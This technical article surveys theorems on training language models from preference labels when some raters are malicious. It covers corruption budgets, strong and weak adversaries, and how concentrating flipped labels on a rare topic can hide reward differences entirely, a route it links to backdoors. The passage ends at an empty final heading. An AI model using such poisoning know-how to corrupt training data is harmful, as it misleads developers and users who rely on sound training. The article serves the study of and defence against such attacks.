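# What impossibility results about corrupted feedback imply for training AI when some raters are malicious

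## How preference training works and how corrupted feedback is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers collect many such labels, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one stage of a longer process, which also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is particularly useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or helpfulness.

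The trainer learns about those qualities from the labels, some of which may come from people who want the training to go wrong. Statisticians have studied learning from partly bad data since the 1960s, and some of their theorems are impossibility results. An impossibility result is a proof that, against a stated kind of attacker, every learning method has at least a stated level of error for some combination of true preferences and attack.

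### From one label to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual preference training procedure into three phases. First, the developer trains a language model on good example answers so that it responds to questions. Second, the language model produces pairs of answers, and raters choose the better answer in each pair. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Third, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

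Raters often use a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but trainers commonly reduce the result to a single bit recording whether A or B won. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. Many public preference datasets now consist of AI judgments.

To get from bits to scores, the trainer needs an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a true reward $r$ and that a rater picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability

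$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If $a$ has reward 2 and $b$ has reward 1, the difference is 1 and $a$ wins about 73% of the time. With a difference of 3, $a$ wins about 95% of the time, and with equal rewards each wins half the time. The probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

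The trainer fits the reward model by making the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each label is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. Its gradient is larger for labels to which the model assigns a lower probability, which helps an attacker. Suppose the reward model already scores $a$ one point above $b$. An honest label in favour of $a$ pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of size 0.27, while a false label in favour of $b$ pushes them together with a gradient of size 0.73. This weighting is appropriate for clean data. If 73 of every 100 labels favour $a$ and 27 favour $b$, the opposing gradients balance when the difference in scores is 1.

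Suppose raters compare this pair 1,000 times, with 731 votes for $a$ and 269 for $b$. An attacker who flips 100 of the votes for $a$ cuts the fitted difference from 1 to about 0.54. An attacker who flips 232 makes the reward model score the worse answer higher.

Policy training comes next. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the language model considered as a rule for turning prompts into answers. The trainer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

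$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model from the first phase. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. It is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers somewhat like those that raters compared, and a policy that moves far enough will find answers whose high scores mean nothing.

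Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. One can run that relation backwards and read a reward off any policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves the loss

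$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. To take a case: with $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one creates an implied reward difference of 0.14, or a predicted win rate of about 53%. For the purposes of corruption the two routes are close relatives. DPO rests on the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and its loss also gives most weight to the labels that contradict the current ranking, false ones included.

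### Two ways to count the damage

How one should score a training method depends on when the labels arrive. In some settings they arrive during training: the learner shows a rater two answers, receives a label, updates, and chooses the next pair. Theorists study this as a dueling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which of them won. The natural measure there is regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always choosing the best action. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, define it over $T$ rounds as

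$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, (v_t^{\mathrm{best}} - v_t) + (v_t^{\mathrm{best}} - v_t') \,\big]$$

where $v_t^{\mathrm{best}}$ is the true reward of the best answer to the prompt in round $t$, and $v_t$ and $v_t'$ are the true rewards of the two answers that the learner showed. If the best answer is worth 1.0 and the learner shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, that round adds 0.5. The sum uses true rewards, never the corrupted ones, so an attacker cannot make a learner look good by inflating its feedback.

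With a fixed dataset, the labels have already been collected and the poor answers in the data harm nobody, so performance is judged by the final model rather than summed over rounds. The usual measure is the suboptimality gap, the difference in true value between the best policy and the policy that training returns. If the best policy has an average value of 0.80 and the trained one has 0.74, the gap is 0.06. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure. A trainer with a fixed dataset also cannot ask for more labels where the evidence is thin, so guarantees about the gap depend on coverage, which is how well the data represents the prompts and answers on which the trained model will be judged.

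Language-model training falls somewhere between the two. Rafailov and colleagues note that learning from human preferences typically uses a fixed batch. But large developers often buy labels in successive batches on answers from their latest model. Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2, whose data collection ran through 14 stages. The suboptimality gap is the better fit within a batch, but regret becomes relevant across many batches because corrupted labels in one batch influence which answers raters see in the next. Dividing regret by the number of answers shown gives a rough conversion between the two measures. For example, a regret of 20,000 over a million rounds, with two answers shown per round, means that the average answer fell 0.01 short of the best.

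### Budget and fraction

Theorists measure an attack by its corruption budget, $C$, which is either the number of labels or the total amount of reward that an attacker may alter over the whole of training. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses numerical rewards and adds up the sizes of the alterations, so an attacker who shifts 10,000 rewards by 0.1 each uses 1,000 of the budget. A preference label is either flipped or not, and every flip has size 1, so the total size of the alterations equals the number of altered rounds, as Di and colleagues point out. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) also counts flips, with one comparison per episode and at most $C$ flipped labels over all episodes.

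The contamination fraction, $\varepsilon$, is the share of a dataset that an attacker may alter or supply. It is the usual measure of corruption in fixed datasets. For example, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses it and extends the problem to several interacting agents.

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $N$ labels can be flipped, the corruption budget is $C = \varepsilon N$ flips. In a dataset of one million labels, a fraction of 1% is a budget of 10,000 flips, and a budget of 1,000 flips is a fraction of 0.1%.

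The two measures diverge as the dataset grows. If a trainer goes from one million labels to ten million, an attacker with a fixed budget of 10,000 flips corrupts 0.1% of the labels instead of 1%. An attacker who controls a fixed 1% of raters still corrupts 1% of the labels, and the number of bad labels rises to 100,000. So a theorem that guarantees good results for a bounded $C$ may guarantee very little when a constant proportion of raters are malicious. The same caution applies to *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which proves that its method recovers the true reward provided that the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so that $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero.

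### What the attacker may do, and when

Two attackers with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ a good deal in power. In the original model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the attacker can only add data. Samples come from a mixture, $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, where $P$ is the distribution of honest data and $Q$ is any distribution the attacker chooses. The number of bad samples is therefore $\varepsilon N$ only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes. With a million labels and $\varepsilon$ of 1%, this variation hardly matters, because the count will nearly always fall within a few hundred of 10,000.

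In the stronger model, the attacker sees the whole honest sample and then replaces up to $\varepsilon N$ records of their choosing. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes this as two extra powers, seeing the samples in advance and removing good ones. To see why removal matters, suppose that 5,000 of a million labels concern medicine doses and the attacker can corrupt 10,000 labels. If the attacker can only add labels, 10,000 false ones on doses would outnumber the honest ones two to one, but a trainer who finds a way to tell the raters apart could still use the honest labels. An attacker who can replace labels could flip all 5,000, leaving no honest evidence about doses, and still have half the budget to spend. Seeing the samples may matter less by itself, because *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that Huber's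 model is equivalent to a version in which the attacker adapts to the honest data but still only adds to it.

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, so anyone comparing two theorems has to read their definitions. Mandal and colleagues use "Huber contamination" for an attacker who inspects the dataset and modifies up to $\varepsilon N$ records, both answers and labels, which is the replacement model. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) reserves the term for an attacker who only adds records.

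When feedback arrives during training, the timing of the corruption also matters. A strong adversary sees the learner's choice and the true label before deciding whether to alter the label. A weak adversary must commit to the alteration before seeing the learner's current choice. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why the difference is so large. Many learning algorithms correct for options they seldom try by scaling up what they observe. For example, if an option is tried one time in a hundred, its observed reward is multiplied by 100. A strong adversary waits until the rare option comes up and then uses one unit of its budget, which moves the learner's estimate by 100. A weak adversary uses budget in every round, whether or not the rare option comes up, so each unit moves the estimate by one on average.

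A better algorithm can avoid that particular multiplication, and Di and Gu construct one, but the strong adversary keeps an advantage that no algorithm removes. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) was the first work to establish the separation for bandits with linear rewards. If $d$ numbers describe each option, the unavoidable cost of corruption is of order $d$ per unit of budget against a strong adversary and $\sqrt{d}$ against a weak one, which for $d = 100$ is a factor of ten. (The budgets are not quite comparable, since the weak adversary's counts the largest alteration planned for any option.)

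A malicious rater is almost by definition a strong adversary, because the rater reads both answers and forms an honest opinion before deciding whether to report the opposite. Di and colleagues model this situation.

### Malice, error and disagreement

Most wrong labels do not come from attackers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts roughly this much inconsistency. If every pair were equally hard and each verdict an independent draw, 68% agreement would mean that people picked the answer they generally favour about 80% of the time.

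Models built on Bradley-Terry don't count any of that as corruption. A rater who picks the worse of two answers 27% of the time, when the formula gives it a 27% chance, uses none of the corruption budget $C$. Corruption is a departure from the formula's probabilities. Bukharin and colleagues represent it by adding an extra term for each label inside the logistic function. With a true difference of 1, for example, a term of −3 cuts the better answer's chance of winning from 73% to 12%. They list personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training among the honest causes, and deliberate mislabelling as the more worrying one. The same term represents all of them. A single label doesn't show whether the rater was malicious or just tired, and if a fifth of a million labels go against the better answer for innocent reasons, an attacker's 10,000 wrong labels are mixed in with 200,000 innocent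 ones.

Careless mistakes differ from an attacker's labels only in their pattern. Careless mistakes are scattered, and a trainer can correct for them if they are random and their rate is known. An attacker's labels are all skewed in the same direction, on the topics where this benefits the attacker.

Honest disagreement complicates this because it also has a pattern. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal, which reflects raters' different beliefs and experiences rather than mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human annotators on a sample of 300 prompts approached 80%. Some of the remaining disagreement will be mistakes, and some will come from people who prefer shorter or blunter answers. Raters who share such a preference will consistently disagree with the majority,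 as coordinated attackers would, so a method that discards labels for consistent disagreement will discard both groups' labels.

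## Error floors that more feedback cannot remove

Random mistakes average out as labels accumulate, but an attacker's one-sided labels leave an error floor, the part of the error that remains however much data the trainer collects. A short algebraic proof that this floor exists uses two possible worlds in which different answers are better, with an attack in each that makes the labels look the same in both. Since no method can distinguish the worlds from the labels, every method gives the wrong answer in at least one.

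### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose that raters compare answers A and B many times and that attackers supply a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes. In world A, where A is better, an honest rater picks A with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and the attackers all vote for B. In world B, where B is better, an honest rater picks A with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$ and the attackers all vote for A. The shares of votes for A are

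$$\text{world A: } (1-\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right) \qquad\qquad \text{world B: } (1-\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)+\varepsilon$$

and they are equal when

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Both shares are then exactly one half. If the malicious votes are scattered at random among the honest ones, each possible dataset is equally likely in both worlds, so no statistic can distinguish them.

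When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, $\delta$ is about 0.026. Attackers can then make an answer's observed win rate 50% whether honest raters prefer it 52.6% or 47.4% of the time. If honest raters are split more evenly than that, attackers can still produce a 50% win rate by splitting their own votes. So no amount of data can show which answer honest raters prefer when the true win rate is between about 47.4% and 52.6%.

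About 360 comparisons of the same pair are enough to reach this limit. At that point, the standard error from randomness in honest ratings is 2.6 percentage points, as large as the distortion the attackers can cause. After a million comparisons, the standard error is 0.05 points, but the attackers can still cause a distortion of 2.6 points. The floor disappears only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the dataset grows, as Bukharin and colleagues assume.

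The calculation assumes that attackers add their own votes. Attackers who can flip honest votes do about twice as much damage, because each flip removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. The worlds then match when $\delta = \varepsilon$, so a 5% attack leaves any split between 45% and 55% unsettled.

A 5% attack does little harm, though, if it is spread evenly across comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 52.6% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.105, so that is the most a trainer loses by choosing the wrong answer. A trainer who tosses a coin loses half of that on average, whichever answer is better. When the vote is lopsided, the attack does not change which answer wins. If 70% of the observed votes favour A, the true rate is between 68.4% and 73.7%, so A is better either way. The argument also assumes that the attackers know which answer honest raters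 prefer, and that the trainer has only anonymous votes on this pair.

### Concentrating the attack

Attackers can concentrate their votes on one topic. Suppose that 0.5% of the labels in a dataset of a million are malicious, and all of them fall on a topic that accounts for 1% of the labels. Then 5,000 of the topic's 10,000 labels are bad, so the formula gives $\delta = \tfrac12$ and the unsettled range runs from 0% to 100%. If honest raters prefer A nine times in ten, the attackers can vote for A one time in ten, which makes the overall vote even. They can do the same with every comparison on the topic, so the trainer can learn nothing about the topic from these labels.

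Attackers who concentrate all their labels in a share $q$ of the data raise the contamination there from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/q$. The table shows this for the same 0.5% of malicious labels.

| Topic's share of all labels | Malicious share within the topic | True win rates left unsettled | Largest reward difference hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 49.7% to 50.3% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 5% | 47.4% to 52.6% | 0.11 |
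| 5% | 10% | 44.4% to 55.6% | 0.22 |
| 2% | 25% | 33.3% to 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 50% | 0% to 100% | no limit |

The damage to the average answer grows much more slowly than the last column suggests. If users ask about a topic as often as raters saw it, a hidden difference of 0.105 on a tenth of the prompts averages 0.0105 over all prompts, compared with 0.01 when the attackers spread the same labels over everything. Concentration matters most when a topic counts for more than its share of the labels, which may happen because users ask about it more often than raters saw it or because mistakes there are more dangerous. An average score over all prompts could easily miss the attack, so a developer who cares about a rare and dangerous topic needs to count the honest labels on that topic. A backdoor is a more extreme case of concentration, since there may be no honest labels at all on inputs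 that contain its trigger.

### Why the floor grows with the number of things to learn

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned the concentration argument into a theorem about fixed datasets. The learner is given $N$ records, each listing a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. It is also given $d$ features for each situation-action pair, and the average reward and the probabilities of the next situation are both linear in those features. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. The attacker inspects the records and replaces up to $\varepsilon N$ of them.

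Under these assumptions, every learning method has some environment and some attack that leave it with a suboptimality gap of at least order $dH\varepsilon$, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. "Order" means up to a constant factor, so the expression gives the floor's growth with $d$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$ but not the size of a particular loss.

The proof uses the simplest case, in which each of the $d$ features stands for one combination of situation and action. The records are divided among these $d$ combinations, so at least one combination gets no more than $1/d$ of the data. With $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and a million records, the least-sampled combination has at most 10,000 records, and the attacker can change 1,000.

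Two environments each have an ordinary combination that yields a reward of 1 in 5% of tries. In the honest environment, no other combination yields any reward. In the attacked environment, the least-sampled combination yields a reward of 1 in 10% of tries, which makes it the best choice. About 1,000 of its 10,000 records show that reward, and the attacker changes them all to 0, so the two datasets look alike. Compared with the best choice, a learner who always chooses the ordinary combination loses 0.05 per step in the attacked environment, and one who always chooses the least-sampled combination loses 0.05 per step in the honest one. Dividing the time equally between the two combinations loses 0.025 per step in both environments.

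The factor $H$ appears because the policy can reach either combination early in the episode and repeat it until the end. Most preference training treats a whole answer as a single action, which makes $H$ equal to 1.

Only the attacked environment contains an attacker, which is one reason why not knowing whether an attack took place itself harms the learner. Zhang and colleagues point out that the construction works even with a weak attacker, who changes only rewards and plans the attack from the data-collection scheme without seeing the records. Choosing the scheme in advance doesn't protect the learner either, because even a perfectly balanced scheme gives each combination only $1/d$ of the data.

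In classical robust statistics, the best methods for estimating a single average from contaminated data have an error that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker guarantee in their setting to the number of tasks. Their learner has to estimate $d$ separate averages from one pool of records, and an attacker who concentrates on one of them raises its contamination to $d\varepsilon$. When $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 for a 1% attack, the guarantee is worthless in the worst case.

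One part of the construction fits language models poorly, because the policy in the proof can move to the poisoned situation and stay there, while a language model doesn't choose its prompts. This lets a single rarely sampled situation decide most of the policy's score. With a fixed mix of prompts and labels spread evenly over them, the same counting argument gives an average loss that grows with the number of alternative answers to each prompt, but not with the number of prompts. The proof's larger figure is still relevant to a developer who looks at the worst-affected topic, because the attacker can put the whole budget there.

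Zhang and colleagues use numerical rewards, but a simple version of the argument works for preference labels. Suppose raters compare each of 20 candidate answers with the same baseline answer, each candidate gets 5% of the labels, and attackers can flip 1% of all labels. If the attackers concentrate on one candidate, they can flip a fifth of its labels. They can then make a candidate that truly beats the baseline 70% of the time appear to tie with it, and do the same for one that wins only 30% of the time. The attack can therefore hide a reward difference of 0.85 in either direction.

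Theorists studying fixed preference datasets have mostly proved how well particular methods do, rather than limits that apply to every method. Mandal and colleagues bound the gap under several coverage assumptions for a method that fits a range of plausible reward models and then picks a policy that does well under a pessimistic one. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) contains an explicit bound based on the relative condition number, which measures how much more weight the target policy puts on some kinds of answer than the dataset does. Both guarantees depend on coverage, which is poorest for the least-sampled combination. There is still little work on deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies a gap in the literature on defending fixed preference datasets against adversaries,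 especially those who steer training towards a chosen policy.

### Comparisons collected during training

When labels arrive during training, the learner can ask again about answers on which the evidence is thin. It still pays a price that grows with $d$. Di and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in $d$ known features and that a strong adversary flips at most $C$ labels over $T$ rounds. They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which regret is at least of order

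$$\frac{d\sqrt{T} + dC}{\kappa}$$

provided that $T$ is at least $dC$ and at least $4d^2/25$. The number $\kappa$ measures how clearly reward differences show up in the votes, and for the moment one can take it to be 1.

The $d\sqrt{T}$ term comes from noise in the comparisons and remains even if every rater is honest. The proof of the $dC$ term uses $d$ options, one of which honest raters would choose 75% of the time against any other. In the first $C$ comparisons that include this best option, the attacker flips a third of its wins, so it wins only half the time. Comparisons between the other options are already coin tosses, so the results don't show which option is best during the attack. To find it, the learner has to show each option $C$ times to get past the attack.

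With 100 options and $C = 1{,}000$, for instance, 25,000 rounds contain 50,000 appearances, since each round shows two options. At most 50 options can have appeared 1,000 times. If the best option is among the other 50, the attacker can leave the learner with no evidence in that option's favour by flipping at most 1,000 labels, and most rounds will have shown two inferior options. The attack needs a strong adversary because it depends on recognising the best option when it comes up.

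Dividing the regret in this result by the number of rounds, $T$, reveals an error floor. The ordinary term becomes $d/\sqrt{T}$ per round and vanishes as data accumulate. The corruption term becomes $dC/T$, which also vanishes if the corruption budget $C$ is fixed. But if a constant fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is malicious, then $C = \varepsilon T$ and the corruption term stays at $d\varepsilon$ per round. This floor has the same form as the one Zhang and colleagues found for $H = 1$.

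Malicious flips and honest noise add equally to total error when $C = \sqrt{T}$. In a million rounds, that is 1,000 flipped labels, or 0.1%, and with fewer flips the noise adds more error than the attack. After 100 million rounds with 0.1% still malicious, $C$ is 100,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 10,000, so the attack adds ten times as much error as the noise. Relative to noise, malicious raters are therefore a bigger problem for large developers than for small ones, because large developers have already used more data to reduce their average error from noise.

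### How clearly reward differences show in the votes

The link function converts a difference in reward into a probability of winning, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on its slope over all possible reward differences. Where the slope is shallow, a large difference in reward changes the votes only slightly, so an attacker can hide that difference by corrupting few labels.

For the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model, the slope is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of winning. It is 0.25 for evenly matched answers and falls quickly as the match becomes one-sided. If every reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, differences can be as large as $2B$, and

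$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B}}.$$

This is 0.105 for $B = 1$ and 0.0025 for $B = 3$. Using 0.0025 in the lower bound would multiply the bound by about 400.

That multiplication would be a mistake, because Di and colleagues prove the lower bound with a specially built link function instead of the logistic function. Their function is a straight line, on which the probability of winning is $\tfrac12$ plus the reward difference, cut off at 0 and 1. To bring in $\kappa$, they change the slope from 1 to $\kappa$ and multiply all the rewards by $1/\kappa$. This leaves the raters' votes unchanged, and regret grows by the same factor as the rewards. The line is shallow everywhere, whereas the logistic function is steepest between nearly equal answers, and a learner that is doing well mostly compares such answers.

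Di and colleagues also analyse an algorithm designed for the logistic function. Its bound has no $1/\kappa$ in the term that grows with $\sqrt{T}$. The factor remains in the corruption term because a strong adversary can concentrate its flips on comparisons where the slope is lowest. Their lower bound does not settle whether this factor is unavoidable under the logistic function.

The two-worlds calculation shows why lopsided comparisons are more vulnerable. Suppose attackers supply 5% of the votes. If A and B appear to tie, their true rewards differ by at most 0.105. But if A appears to beat a poor answer C 90% of the time, the true win rate could be anything from 89.5% to 94.7%, and A's advantage over C anything from 2.14 to 2.89. If B also appears to beat C 90% of the time, a trainer who has compared A and B only with C can't rule out a difference of 0.75 between them, about seven times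 the maximum when they appear to tie in a direct comparison. At an observed win rate of 95%, there is no upper limit on the advantage, because the true rate could be 100%. An attacker can therefore distort the estimated difference between two good answers less when they are compared with each other than when each is compared with a bad one.

### Why more raters stop helping

A trainer might hope to outvote the attackers by asking several raters about each pair. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how far this can go. Over $K$ episodes, $M$ sources each judge the learner's output against the output of a fixed reference policy. A source may be a person, an AI judge or an automated test. Each source has a budget $\omega$, which limits how far its probabilities may stray from the ideal ones, added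 up over all episodes. Regret counts lost probability of beating the reference. In the worst case it is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\right\}.$$

More raters reduce the first term by averaging out noise, but do not change the second. The two terms are equal at $M = K/\omega^2$ raters, and adding more does not lower the maximum. With $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\omega = 200$, the noise term is 1,000 for one rater, 500 for four and 200 for 25. A hundred raters would reduce it to 100, but the second term would keep the maximum at 200. At a dollar per label, the low end of Lambert's estimate, going from 25 raters to 100 would cost an extra $75 million.

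That formula leaves out the size of the problem. In the fuller version of the theorem, the noise term is $\sqrt{dHK/M}$ and $\omega$ is unchanged. If $dH$ is 100, the crossover in the example moves from 25 raters to 2,500, so the figure of 25 is best read as an illustration of how the terms trade off.

The budget $\omega$ limits the total change in preference probabilities, not the number of flipped labels. If honest raters prefer an answer 52% of the time and a malicious rater always reports the opposite of the honest verdict, the probability falls from 52% to 48%, which uses 0.04 of the budget. At that rate, $\omega = 200$ covers 5,000 comparisons. If honest raters prefer an answer 90% of the time, each reversal uses 0.8 and the same budget covers 250.

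The proof of the $\omega$ term is another two-worlds argument. In each world, a different one of two actions beats the reference with probability $\tfrac12 + \omega/K$, which is 50.02% in the example, and the other ties with the reference. Every source reports a fair coin toss. This deviates from the truth by 0.0002 in each episode where the learner plays the better action, so even a million such episodes stay within the budget of 200. Since the labels contain no information about which action is better, the learner picks the worse one at least half the time in one of the worlds, and its regret there is at least 100.

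Every source deviates in this proof, so the theorem poorly describes a few malicious raters among many honest ones. If only a minority deviated, the trainer could look for them by comparing raters with one another. The result fits a bias that all sources share, such as a misleading instruction in the guidelines or a set of AI judges built on the same faulty model. Recruiting more raters under the same instructions would not correct such a bias. The loss in the example is also small, at 200 wins in a million episodes, or 0.02%. It becomes serious when the average deviation stays constant throughout training. Shi and colleagues note that if $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, no method can guarantee that the average loss shrinks towards zero.

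### When nothing limits the corruption

All of these theorems limit the attacker in some way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what a learner can achieve when the attacker has no such limit. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. The corruption may come from a hijacked channel, a software bug or a broken sensor. If every combination of true rewards and corruption functions is possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

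The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes so that the learner observes the same rewards. Lowering regret in one world therefore raises it by the same amount in the other. For example, suppose a learner chooses 100 times between two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0. A policy that chooses the first action 70 times has a regret of 30 in the original world and 70 in the mirror world. Choosing each action 50 times gives the lowest worst-case regret, 50 in both worlds, while the worst policy has a worst-case regret of 100.

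Preference labels reach the same point when half of them may be malicious. At $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$, the formula $\delta = \varepsilon/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ gives $\delta = \tfrac12$, so the votes can be identical whether everyone prefers A or everyone prefers B.

Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, since without any restriction on the corruption, the observed rewards have no connection to the true ones. The theorem is useful because it shows that every guarantee must rest on an assumption about the corruption. They assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most a given number of the others are corrupt. The equivalent for preference training is to assume that some data can be trusted and to set a limit on how much of the rest is corrupt. Such assumptions aren't always enough, since they also show that Bayesian learners that try to allow for corruption can still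 come close to the maximum regret in otherwise easy environments.

### From known features to neural networks

The two-worlds argument applies to neural networks because it assumes nothing about how the trainer processes the labels. If two worlds produce the same data, a neural reward model can't distinguish them. The argument requires that both worlds be plausible, though. A pretrained model may already contain evidence about which answer is better, which would give the trainer information beyond the labels.

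The factor $d$ is much harder to carry over. In the theorems, $d$ is the number of features in a list that the learner knows from the start, and the true reward is exactly linear in these features. A neural reward model may have billions of parameters, but substituting that number for $d$ makes no sense. With $d$ at seven billion, a single false label among a million would destroy the guarantee. The proofs require situations where honest labels about one reveal nothing about another, and a network's parameters are not situations of that kind.

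The closest match is a reward model in which the developer freezes the network and trains only its final layer. If 4,096 outputs feed that layer, the score is linear in 4,096 known features. If the true reward is also linear in those features, the worst-case floor reaches its maximum at a contamination of about 0.024%. This figure assumes the least favourable set of 4,096 features, in which each can be attacked separately. Real features overlap, so honest labels on one topic provide some evidence about others. When developers train the whole network, the features also change in response to the labels, including the malicious ones. Di and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and Zhang and colleagues list a robust method for them among the open problems for fixed datasets.

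Theorists have two substitutes for $d$. Shi and colleagues use the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no input's value can be determined from the values at earlier inputs, to prove an upper bound on regret for general classes of reward functions. This bound limits their algorithm's regret but doesn't establish a minimum regret for every algorithm. They calculate concrete numbers for the bound only for linear models.

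The other substitute is coverage. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, drop both linear rewards and the Bradley-Terry model. They study a language model that stays fixed while a learned preference model compares several of its answers and chooses among them. They measure how far the resulting policy falls short of one that no other policy beats more than half the time. The shortfall is at most of order

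$$\text{preference-model error} \times \text{coverage factor}$$

and in the worst case no algorithm does better. The error is an average over answers that the language model typically gives. The coverage factor is large when some answers are rare. If the rarest answer has a probability of 2%, the factor is 50, so an average error of 0.01 could lead to a shortfall of order 0.5.

Hosseini and colleagues take the preference model's error as given and do not study poisoned labels. To apply their work to malicious feedback, we would also need to know how much error a given fraction of bad labels causes in a neural preference model. That depends on how the network generalises. If it applies honest evidence from common topics to rare ones, an attacker will find it harder to isolate a topic than the linear theorems suggest. But an attack on one topic will damage others if false evidence also spreads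 between topics.

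## The cost of not knowing how much feedback is malicious

The error floors described so far apply even to a learner who knows the corruption budget $C$. Trainers rarely know it, but the methods with the best guarantees against attack need a value for $C$ before they start, so the trainer has to choose one. Too low a value leaves the model exposed to attack, and too high a value slows learning even when every rater is honest.

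Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a simple method that shows where the figure enters. The learner tries several options in rotation, averages the reward from each, and drops an option once its average is clearly below the best. After $N$ tries of an option, the margin of error on its average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C}{N}$$

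where $\delta$ is the chance of error that the learner accepts. The first term allows for noise, and the second for an attacker who spends the whole budget on this one option. With $\delta$ at 5% and 10,000 tries, the margin is 0.02 if the learner assumes no corruption, 0.12 if it assumes $C = 1{,}000$, and 1.02 if it assumes $C = 10{,}000$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so in the last case the learner can't yet drop anything, even an option that has never earned a reward. It goes on showing bad options for longer, whether or not anyone is attacking.

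### Why good performance on clean data makes attacks cheap

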